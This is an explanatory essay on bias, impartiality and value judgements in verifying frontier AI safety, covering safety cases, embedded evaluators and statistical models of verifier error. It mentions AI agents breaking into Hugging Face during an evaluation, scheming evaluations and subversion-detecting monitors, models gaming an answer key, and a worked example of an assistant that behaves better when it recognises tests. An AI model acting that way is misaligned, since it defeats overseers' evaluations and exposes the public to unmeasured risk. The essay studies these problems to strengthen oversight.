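# Bias and objectivity in judging whether AI systems are safe

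## What verifiers of safety decide, and where their judgement enters

Safety verification means producing and weighing evidence on whether a system meets stated safety requirements. Engineers have long done this for ships, aircraft and railways, and in recent years companies, nonprofits and government institutes have begun to do it for artificial intelligence. A verifier is any person, organisation or program that produces such evidence or gives a verdict on it. The verdict usually depends on judgement, because verifiers pick the tests, interpret the results and decide when they have enough evidence. At any of these steps, habits of mind, loyalty to colleagues, instructions from managers or money can introduce bias, a systematic error towards one answer. Engineers have long asked how far verifiers can keep bias out of their verdicts. The question is harder for AI because the evidence is often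 ambiguous and the company that built the system usually holds most of it.

### Evidence, roles and the safety case

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) defines verifying a system as determining whether it meets a set of requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, defines it as the process of providing objective evidence that the system conforms to them. One of the paper's examples is a requirement that a self-driving vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check this directly before release. If accidents occur at random, the vehicle would have to drive about three million hours without an accident before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit,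 which would take one car about 340 years of driving day and night. Engineers therefore translate the requirement into smaller ones, on how reliably the sensors, actuators and control system must work, and check those by logical proof, physical tests or simulation. Deciding whether the smaller requirements are enough to ensure the original one is itself a judgement, and Leahy and colleagues list checking this step among the problems that still need research.

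The developer is the organisation that built the system. Haugen's *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* (2019) classifies other organisations using a rule from the IEEE standard. A body counts as a verification organisation if it specifies the test procedures, tests the system with its own tools and follows up the failures it finds. A body that watches someone else's tests or reads their results is an assessor. An assessor can spot a weak inference or a missing test, but cannot find a fault that the developer's tests missed.

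AI has examples of both. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were assessors in the strict sense. They wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and worked only from the internal risk report of the developer, Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI, by contrast, describes some of its outside testing as open-ended work in which the teams use their own methods, which is closer to what Haugen means by verification.

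Someone has to connect evidence to a conclusion before it proves much. A safety case does this through a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, with one claim at the top, narrower claims under it, and evidence at the bottom. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured this way. Its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) makes eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, concerning Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the particular training of the models being assessed, and its direct assessment of their alignment.

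Haugen would call only the last of these primary evidence, because it comes from examining the product; evidence about how a developer made the product is circumstantial and needs a further inference. None of the four sub-claims is stronger than "unlikely", and two are only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is legitimate if the four lines of evidence could fail separately, but much less so if they share a blind spot, and someone has to judge which is the case. Haugen also warns that a safety case without objective evidence is just another coherent story. By "objective" he means impartial, so objective evidence may still be wrong.

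### Assessing a frontier model in late 2026

A developer starts with capability tests, which measure the harm a model can do if someone tries to make it, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws. Behavioural tests measure whether the model, unprompted, tends to deceive, manipulate, or game the scoring of its tasks. The developer then combines the results in a risk report and assigns a rating. In its documentation for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", having earlier rated it "very low".

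Outside review is changing fastest. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

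What outside verifiers should do once a developer gives them access is largely undecided. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had proposed one in January, with four levels of assurance, and placed the best practice of the time at the lowest level. They also observed that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Unlike ship surveyors, who work from a rulebook, AI verifiers in 2026 devise many of their own rules as they work, often in negotiation with the company they are assessing.

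### Where judgement enters

Verifiers choose what to test before they have any results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the practice of giving outside evaluators only the finished model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside the company), so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

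Apollo has since had to make the same choice. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests suggest no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it inside the company, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Apollo's programme at OpenAI, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), covers four matching areas but not misuse by customers, which another team might have put first.

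Testers also have to judge how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, because there is no rule for when to stop. A capability test shows only what a model did on that occasion, so a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester gave up early. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had limited time with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores.

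Someone must also decide what counts as a pass. Anthropic's safety policy contains a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out its two conditions. First, overall capabilities must be progressing, or the company must expect them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. Both conditions leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them, including which past period to use as the baseline.

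In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's later findings for October and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depends on how the reader treats a near miss.

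Verifiers also have to interpret ambiguous results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, partly on the basis of a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) found that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The reviewers also objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. They still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence had since come in, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, they would probably have disagreed. Since a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor, there is good reason to review the two separately.

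Ideally, a verifier stops when further testing would no longer change the verdict, but in practice the end date is usually set by contract. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that the nonprofit research lab, one of four outside assessors, has six weeks from early December 2026, and that OpenAI will decide on any request for further access. Apollo has four months. Neither period is based on evidence about how long the problems take to find. Systems also keep changing after testing stops, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

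The verifier and the developer share the remaining decision about what to tell the public. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared with a majority of its most informative evidence removed. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. Transluce has a comparable right but is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

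Developers also make choices in reporting, and wording alone can shift a reader's impression. Brinsa notes that the private version of Anthropic's August report called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, although the company thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. The public version included only the firmer sentence.

### Bias, noise and ignorance

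A wrong verdict at any of these points need not come from bias. Bias is error in one direction. Noise is scatter: verifiers, or one verifier on different days, reach different answers from the same evidence with no common lean. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2. Three teams that report 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 agree nicely and are biased; three that report 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 are noisy, but their average is exactly right. Statisticians write the relation as

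$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the distance of the average answer from the truth and variance measures the scatter around that average. Adding more teams and averaging their answers shrinks the scatter. It does nothing about a lean that they all share.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how widely verifiers' estimates could vary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress on one index of capability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. One team produced all of these numbers, so they do not measure disagreement between verifiers, but separate teams could each have defended a different one. This variation also makes room for bias. When reasonable methods give results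 on both sides of the threshold of 2, an analyst who would like the answer to be below it can find a respectable method that gives that result, perhaps without noticing the preference.

Ignorance differs from bias because a verifier who lacks evidence cannot make up for it by being fair. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, the company had to worsen an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. An impartial reader of the earlier file would have made the same mistake. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" on misalignment is another example, since the company attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

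The evidence can also be biased before a verifier examines it. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. If testers also appear to be lab employees, they may see a safer system than the public gets, and even fair-minded testers would then consistently overestimate its safety.

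Nobody can tell the three apart from a single verdict. Counting one blank survey answer as a "no" might be a mistake or a sign of bias, but a long run of mistakes in the developer's favour would be hard to explain as chance.

### Haugen's division of biases

Writing about ships, Haugen distinguished biases by where they come from. He worked at DNV GL, a classification society, which publishes safety rules for vessels and checks that owners comply. A ship may not operate without the society's certificate. Surveyors board each vessel every year, and every five years the owner puts it in dry dock so that they can take equipment apart. This routine works better for inspecting a worn propeller shaft than for checking a software update, which a local surveyor can hardly verify, and Haugen expected programs to take over part of the checking. He worried that a developer who builds both the ship's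 control system and the program that checks it would put the same errors into both, and he needed names for those errors.

Haugen uses "cognitive bias" to mean bias that arises from flaws in human thinking, such as confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and groupthink (members of a group coming to think alike). Societal bias arises from outside pressure, which may be financial, managerial or organisational. Haugen considers societal biases easier to see and therefore easier to constrain. His paper argues its case without experiments, and it recommends independent checking of the kind his employer sold. His classification is still useful because it sorts errors by cause, and a remedy has to address the cause; training in statistics, for example, will not help an engineer whose manager has already promised a release date.

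Haugen remarks that the two kinds of bias interact. His example is groupthink, which grows out of belonging to the same organisation and sharing its values. He classes it as a cognitive bias, though the employer creates the conditions for it. The same applies to an analyst inside a company who looks at 1.97 and writes "not yet". A manager may have made the preferred answer clear, or the analyst may have spent so long among colleagues who expected that answer that no one had to say it.

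## Objectivity as impartiality rather than truth

On either explanation, the analyst who looks at 1.97 and writes "not yet" has been less than objective. Yet the true figure may well be below 2, in which case a biased analyst has written something true. Explaining what went wrong requires deciding what objectivity is, and philosophers use the word in several senses. In practice, a judgment can be objective in one sense but not in another.

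### Four senses of the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* starts with the most natural sense of objectivity, faithfulness to the facts. In this sense, a false claim cannot be objective, however carefully someone arrived at it. Verifiers can't use this sense to check their own work, because they would already need to know whether the system is safe. The sociologist Harry Collins described the same problem in physics and called it the experimenter's regress. In the 1970s, physicists disagreed about attempts to detect gravitational waves. To know whether a detector worked, they had to know whether its results were correct, and to know that, they needed a working detector.

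AI testers face a similar problem when they build a new test for deception. If it finds none, either the model is honest or the test is poor. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied to Collins that experimenters can settle such disputes by calibrating their equipment and eliminating possible sources of error. Testers can similarly calibrate a test by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the test detects it, although this only shows that the test detects the kinds of faults people think to plant.

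In a second sense, objectivity is freedom from values, which requires scientists to keep moral, political and personal values out of gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, argues that this ideal conflates two demands. The first is that researchers not let values take the place of evidence, as they do when they ignore a result because they dislike it. Douglas calls meeting this demand detached objectivity. The second, much stronger demand is that values play no role at all, which she rejects because someone has to decide which errors are worse.

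People also call a procedure objective if it gives the same outcome no matter who carries it out. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice exam, which anyone with the key can mark. A benchmark scored by a script is objective in this sense. But whoever wrote the rules chose what to count and where to put the pass mark, so the procedure still reflects their values. Rigid rules can also force people to disregard relevant evidence. For example, a script that checks only final answers will give full marks to a model that got them by finding the answer key.

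The remaining sense is agreement among critics. Douglas distinguishes cases where observers happen to agree from cases where they have argued the matter through. The philosopher Helen Longino bases her account on argument, and considers a method of inquiry objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism". This requires channels for criticism, shared standards, a community that changes its practice in response to criticism, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. Redacted safety reports make such criticism hard because the critics have less evidence than the developer they are criticising.

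Agreement does not guarantee truth either. Douglas points out that a group can share an illusion, especially if its members think alike. A more varied group reduces that risk but has fewer shared standards to argue from. Freedman (2009) objects that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context.

Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to another. For instance, one person working alone can confirm a result by several methods without anyone else's agreement. Guy Axtell, whose book *Objectivity* (2016) is the source of Haugen's definition, adopts her list. In a symposium on the book, introduced by Aikin's *A Pluralist Theory of Objectivity*, Thomas Dabay objected that listing the ways people use a word does not prove that it names several different things. Axtell replied that the history and practice of inquiry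 are relevant to what objectivity is. He also said that the kinds he recognises all reflect norms of impartial reasoning, though none reduces to another.

In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) argues that what objectivity avoids is risks of error that come from human failings. On her account, people call something objective when they rely on it because they believe that someone has averted important risks of this kind. In a later paper, she gives the example of a researcher who leaves out relevant data but promptly takes it into account after hearing about it. It would be odd to say this researcher lacked objectivity, since the omission came from ignorance. Her account also explains why objectivity doesn't bring certainty. The precautions may fail, some risks may be unidentified, or something unrelated to human failings may distort the result.

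Koskinen deliberately leaves open which risks matter, since that depends on the field. In safety verification, an obvious risk is that someone's interests will influence the verdict. Impartiality is objectivity with respect to that risk. It is a better standard for verification than faithfulness to the facts because outsiders can look for partiality without first knowing whether the system is safe.

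### What the ISO standards define

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity" in ISO/IEC 17065, the 2012 standard for bodies that certify products, as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Impartiality*. NIST's *Impartiality*, an entry in a lexicon on the US standards institute's website, quotes the same definition from ISO's standard for inspection bodies. On its own, this definition is of limited help because it leaves "objectivity" undefined.

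A note to the certification standard makes the definition usable by tying objectivity to conflicts of interest. A certifier is objective if it has none, or has dealt with them well enough that they do not harm its work. A second note, which lists other terms that help to convey the idea, including independence, neutrality and freedom from bias, is less useful because defining impartiality by those terms would be circular.

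The term "objective evidence" comes from a different standard, the ISO 9000 vocabulary for quality management. The 2015 edition, as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Objective evidence*, defines it as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". (ISO published a fifth edition, *Quality management* (2026), in May 2026.) People can obtain such data by observation, measurement or test, and for an audit the data should be relevant and verifiable. The definition does not mention impartiality or conflicts of interest.

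So the two definitions are not circular, but they use "objective" for two unrelated things, the position of the people judging and the quality of the data. A developer with a large stake in the outcome can still provide objective evidence, such as a genuine, verifiable test log, while a certifier with no conflicts of interest may have no real evidence.

The note on conflicts of interest also describes the verifier's situation, but the public needs to know whether that situation affected the verdict. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a general vocabulary for the field, added impartiality and independence as separate terms. The distinction is sensible because a verifier can judge fairly despite ties to a developer, or can favor the developer without any ties, for example from liking its staff.

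### An exact definition and the swap test

Let $V$ be the verdict, $E$ the evidence, and $B$ the party that benefits if the verdict is favourable. A verifier is impartial if

$$P(V = v \mid E = e,\ B = b) = P(V = v \mid E = e)$$

for every verdict $v$, body of evidence $e$ and beneficiary $b$. In words, once someone knows the evidence, finding out whose interests the verdict serves does not help to predict it. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

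The definition uses probabilities because verifiers are noisy. An impartial verifier may pass a borderline file one day and fail it the next, so long as the file's chance of passing doesn't depend on which developer submitted it. Developers don't have to pass equally often, since one that builds safer systems will have better evidence and earn more passes. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses "impartiality" more strictly, to mean accepting theories only on such grounds as accuracy and explanatory power. The definition above excludes much less. For example, it allows a verifier to demand unusually strong evidence from everyone out of moral concern for the public.

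The swap test applies the definition by replacing the developer's name on the file with a rival's, changing nothing else, and checking whether the verdict changes. Because verdicts are noisy, testing one verifier on one file proves little. Suppose 200 verifiers read the same borderline file, a random half of them under each name, and 70 of the 100 in one group pass it but only 50 in the other. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten verifiers in each group, a gap of 7 passes to 5 could easily be due to chance.

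AI safety does not have 200 qualified verifiers available, and many of those it has would recognise a famous model from the file anyway. The test is therefore mostly a thought experiment for overall verdicts. It is more practical for the smaller judgements that support them, such as whether a given transcript shows deception, because a large evaluation can supply thousands of transcripts.

A developer's name also carries information. Haugen accepts that a supplier's record of building similar systems is a legitimate reason for confidence, and a verifier who gives weight to that record isn't being partial. The solution is to write the record into the file and keep it there when the name changes.

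More seriously, swapping one developer for another cannot reveal a verifier who is lenient towards every developer that pays. To detect this leniency, the experimenter has to change the client's interests, for example by telling half the verifiers that the client is an insurer who would rather see the system fail.

The test also checks only how the verifier reads the file, which may already be one-sided. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A verifier can be completely impartial in reading a file assembled under those conditions. To detect bias in the file itself, the swap has to happen before anyone chooses the tests.

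### Impartial or partial, right or wrong

Suppose a requirement allows an AI assistant to disclose private data in at most 10 of every 10,000 sessions, and verifiers run 10,000 test sessions to check.

If the assistant's true disclosure rate is 3 per 10,000, the verifiers see about 3 disclosures and pass it. Their judgment is right, and it is impartial because they would have passed the assistant whatever its name.

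Now suppose the true rate is 40, but the assistant recognises 95 per cent of the test sessions as tests and discloses nothing in those. In the other 500 sessions it behaves as usual, which produces 2 disclosures on average. The verifiers therefore pass a system whose true rate is four times the limit. They are impartial but wrong, and the swap test would not reveal the error, because they would have made the same mistake for anybody. Running 100,000 sessions of the same kind would make things worse, because it would produce about 20 disclosures, which is the same false rate with a narrower margin of error.

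Training might have made the model more careful with prompts that look like exam questions, without any intent to deceive. The recent evidence is also milder than this example, since Transluce found small effects on average when it varied the apparent user. But a small effect can still change the result near the limit. An assistant whose true rate is 11 passes if the tests show 9.

The verifiers need a different kind of evidence here. Douglas counts the convergence of separate methods on one result as a form of objectivity, but warns that the methods may share a source of error. Two test suites with equally artificial prompts will give the same wrong rate. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after deployment, using incidents and monitoring of real use. Real sessions avoid the problem of artificial prompts because there is no test to recognise, but by then the public is already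 exposed.

A partial verifier can be right by luck. A verifier who owes the developer a favour might pass the assistant without opening the file. If the true rate is 3, the verdict is correct, and readers could not distinguish it from an honest one. The same verifier would be both partial and wrong about an assistant that had a true rate of 40 and did not recognise tests, perhaps explaining away 40 observed disclosures as quirks of the test set while counting every such disclosure against a rival.

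This is also why a long run of correct verdicts is weak evidence of a good verifier. If 95 of every 100 systems meet the requirement, someone who passes everything will be right 95 per cent of the time.

A verifier who decides by tossing a coin is impartial. The chance of a pass is one half regardless of the evidence or who benefits, so the verifier meets the definition of impartiality and gets a perfect result on the swap test. But the verdicts are useless because they don't depend on the evidence. A useful verifier must be more likely to pass a safe system than an unsafe one, which requires competence and decent evidence. Impartiality only ensures that the verdict doesn't depend on who benefits.

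### Haugen's argument, and whether impartiality is worth having

Haugen reasons from process to trust. Set out by its premises, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Objectivity belongs to the process by which people reach a result. They call the result objective only because of how they reached it.
2. If the process that generates the evidence is objective, the evidence is trustworthy.
3. Trustworthy evidence may still fail to reveal the truth about the system.

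He concludes that verifiers should make the process as objective as possible and must still examine the product itself. He allows them to have interests. A classification society, for instance, exists to promote the safety goals of the maritime authorities, but it may not favour the parties that have put time, money and prestige into the ship.

The first premise comes from Axtell and is mostly a decision about how to use a word. The assistant that recognises tests illustrates the third. The second premise is the weakest, because Haugen assumes part of it and because the coin-tosser is a counterexample if objectivity means only impartiality. Haugen can partly defend it, because he says elsewhere that sound scientific methods, acknowledged tools and knowledge of the field also support objectivity. Adding competence makes the premise plausible. Koskinen would still replace "trust" with "reliance",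 because a method can disappoint us but can't betray us as a person can.

If an impartial verdict can be false, and a coin can be impartial, it is tempting to conclude that impartiality is worth very little. The formula for mean squared error shows why that is wrong. Its bias term can be split into a part that comes from interests, $b_I$, and a part that comes from the method, $b_M$:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (b_I + b_M)^2 + \text{variance}.$$

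Suppose verifiers are estimating an assistant's disclosures per 10,000 sessions. Their method misses 4 disclosures, their wish to please the developer lowers the estimate by another 3, and the variance between verifiers is 4. The mean squared error is $(-7)^2 + 4 = 53$. Without the wish to please, it falls to $(-4)^2 + 4 = 20$. Averaging independent estimates from four verifiers who still want to please the developer cuts the variance to 1, but the error is still 50. In this example, impartiality reduces the error far more than adding three verifiers does, even though it doesn't make anyone's estimate correct.

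Impartiality does not always help. A hostile verifier who adds 3 would partly cancel the method's error and end up with $(-1)^2 + 4 = 5$, which is better than the impartial colleague's 20. But nobody can rely on this, because the prejudice has to be about the right size and in the opposite direction to an error that no one has measured. Anyone who had measured the error could correct for it directly.

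Impartial errors also distort comparisons less. Suppose two assistants have true failure rates of 12 and 9, and the method misses 4 for each. The verifiers report 8 and 5, which are too low but in the right order. If they subtract another 5 from the worse one to please its developer, they report 3 and 5, and a buyer picks the wrong assistant. This advantage depends on the method's error being about the same for every system. The error may differ when models recognise tests, because the method most underestimates the rate of the model that recognises them best.

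Randomised trials in medicine are a similar case. Chance decides who gets which treatment, so researchers cannot reserve the one they favour for the healthiest patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted such trials in the 1960s and 1970s to regain public trust after thalidomide and other scandals. Random assignment addresses only one kind of bias, so other safeguards should be added to it rather than replace it.

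### Trust that does not come from evidence

People also trust verdicts for reasons that have little to do with how anyone reached them. Haugen warns about two of these reasons, one of which is authority. Haugen, who works for a classification society himself, gives the example of an expert who asks for trust because of such a society's 150 years of successful history. People expect those in formal positions to make fewer mistakes, so they ask them for less evidence. Haugen thinks it is hard to say whether this is trust or obedience, but in either case people don't examine the evidence.

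Standards can have the same effect. Some industries treat IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, as *the* safety standard. Haugen says he has seen no evidence on whether following it makes systems reliable or merely correlates with reliability.

The swap test also works on readers. If they become less confident in a respected verifier's report when it carries an unknown laboratory's name, their confidence was based partly on the verifier's name. That can be reasonable, since a verifier's record is evidence, just as a developer's is. But someone must have kept that record, including the verdicts that turned out wrong, and verifiers of frontier AI have had little time to build one.

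Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency can designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. These requirements are reasonable, but an organisation could meet them all and gain official status before anyone knew how often its verdicts were right. Kalkar and colleagues would apply each finding only to the version, uses and conditions examined, which would at least stop people from treating a verifier's reputation as evidence that systems it never tested are safe.

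The other source is a coherent story. Haugen cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who holds that confidence is a feeling that reflects how coherent the information is and how easy it is to process. Safety cases are especially prone to this because their writers arrange the claims to fit together. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely, a reader who finds every claim convincing may feel about 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, but the chance that all five hold is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent. Adding a sixth such claim might well make the argument read better, but it would lower that chance to about 53 per cent.

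## Whether a verifier can be free of values

A reader who correctly calculates a 59 per cent chance that a safety case holds still has to decide whether that is enough. It might be enough for a program that recommends films, but it would be far too low for one that steers a ferry. The evidence can be equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from how much harm a mistake would do. Many philosophers of science conclude that nobody can accept or reject a claim of safety without a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good or bad and how much it matters. If so, two impartial verifiers could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

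### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known early version of the argument from inductive risk. The argument can also be applied to verification.

1. Verifiers, as part of their job, accept or reject the claim that a system is safe.
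2. Evidence never makes that claim certain.
3. Verifiers therefore have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

So verifiers make value judgements while verifying, not only when they choose what to work on. To use Rudner's examples, anyone would demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

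The same choice arises in statistics. The self-driving car's three million accident-free hours would give testers 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent they would need about 4.6 million, or roughly 525 years of driving instead of 340. Testers can calculate the hours for each level, but choosing a level means deciding how much delay to accept for a lower risk of releasing a dangerous car.

Rudner concentrated on the final verdict, but Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same kind of decision throughout a study, even in the recording of data. In a study completed in 1978, toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. If a pathologist calls doubtful slides cancerous, the result may be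 needless regulation, but calling them healthy may leave people exposed to dioxin. People who grade AI transcripts for deception face a similar choice when an answer is misleading but perhaps not deliberately so.

Rudner claimed that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that a scientist who settles doubtful cases by rolling a die does not obviously rely on any moral view. Douglas's version of the argument avoids this objection by holding that scientists *should* weigh the consequences of their mistakes. Everyone else has a duty to consider the harm they can foresee their mistakes causing, which is why reckless driving is an offence, and she sees no good reason to exempt scientists. The duty covers only foreseeable consequences, but foreseeing them is a large part of a safety verifier's job.

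Sikorski (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, objects that letting values help to justify findings would also legitimise biased methods. Douglas's answer is that values may determine how much evidence a claim needs but may not replace evidence. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce. A pathologist who wants to protect a dioxin manufacturer can call every doubtful slide healthy and claim the aim was to avoid overregulation. Fixing the standard of proof before anyone sees the results helps, because it is harder to choose a standard that suits the client without knowing the results.

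### A threshold for approval

The argument can be made exact. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that a system is harmful. Let $D$ be the cost of wrongly refusing a safe system and $H$ the cost of wrongly approving a harmful one, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Approving then has an expected cost of $pH$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Approval is the better choice when

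$$pH < (1-p)D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

This applies the rule that a rational agent picks the action with the best expected value, which Jeffrey (1956) uses in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

Suppose two impartial verifiers assess an AI system that reads medical scans, and both put the probability that it is harmful at 5 per cent. One considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which sets the threshold for refusal at 10 per cent, and approves the system. The other considers it ninety-nine times as bad, which sets the threshold at 1 per cent, and refuses. Neither has misread the evidence, and neither would change their verdict if a rival had built the system. More testing would make them agree only if it moved their estimate below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent.

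The formula can also be used to infer a verifier's values from its verdicts. Approving a system at 5 per cent makes sense only if the verifier thinks $H$ is less than 19 times $D$, and refusing one at 3 per cent makes sense only if the verifier thinks $H$ is more than about 32 times $D$. A verifier who approves one developer's system at 5 per cent and refuses a rival's at 3 per cent, when $H$ and $D$ are the same for both, cannot defend both verdicts with one set of values. So if a verifier publishes its estimates, outsiders can detect partiality even though the verifier has values.

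The rule is less useful when $H$ is enormous. If a wrongful approval is a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the risks of a frontier model that precisely. For cases without usable probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had yet explained when.

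### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because that standard is too strict for the vet.

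This argument is strong when the system is a general-purpose AI model. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need independent verification. A single verdict of "safe" would cover uses in which mistakes cause very different amounts of harm.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that reporting a probability of 5 per cent means accepting the claim that the probability is 5 per cent, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept claims about probabilities either, though he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his view. His reply works for belief, since people can be 5 per cent confident of something without accepting a theory about their own confidence. But a verifier has to publish a number, and other people will act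 on it. METR's analyses of Anthropic's progress gave figures on both sides of the threshold of 2, so deciding which figure to put first had foreseeable consequences.

Earlier choices are also hard to express as probabilities. Douglas gives the example of epidemiologists who take causes of death from death certificates. The certificates are unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to calculate its effect on the final result. Brown argues in *For Values in Science* that such choices in a study are too numerous and complex for scientists to pass them all on to whoever uses the results.

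### Hedged findings

Betz's proposal is more flexible and doesn't require probabilities. Experts who know too little to give a probability can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from certain assumptions. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which policymakers take for granted. Some doubt always remains, but Betz considers it irrelevant to any practical decision.

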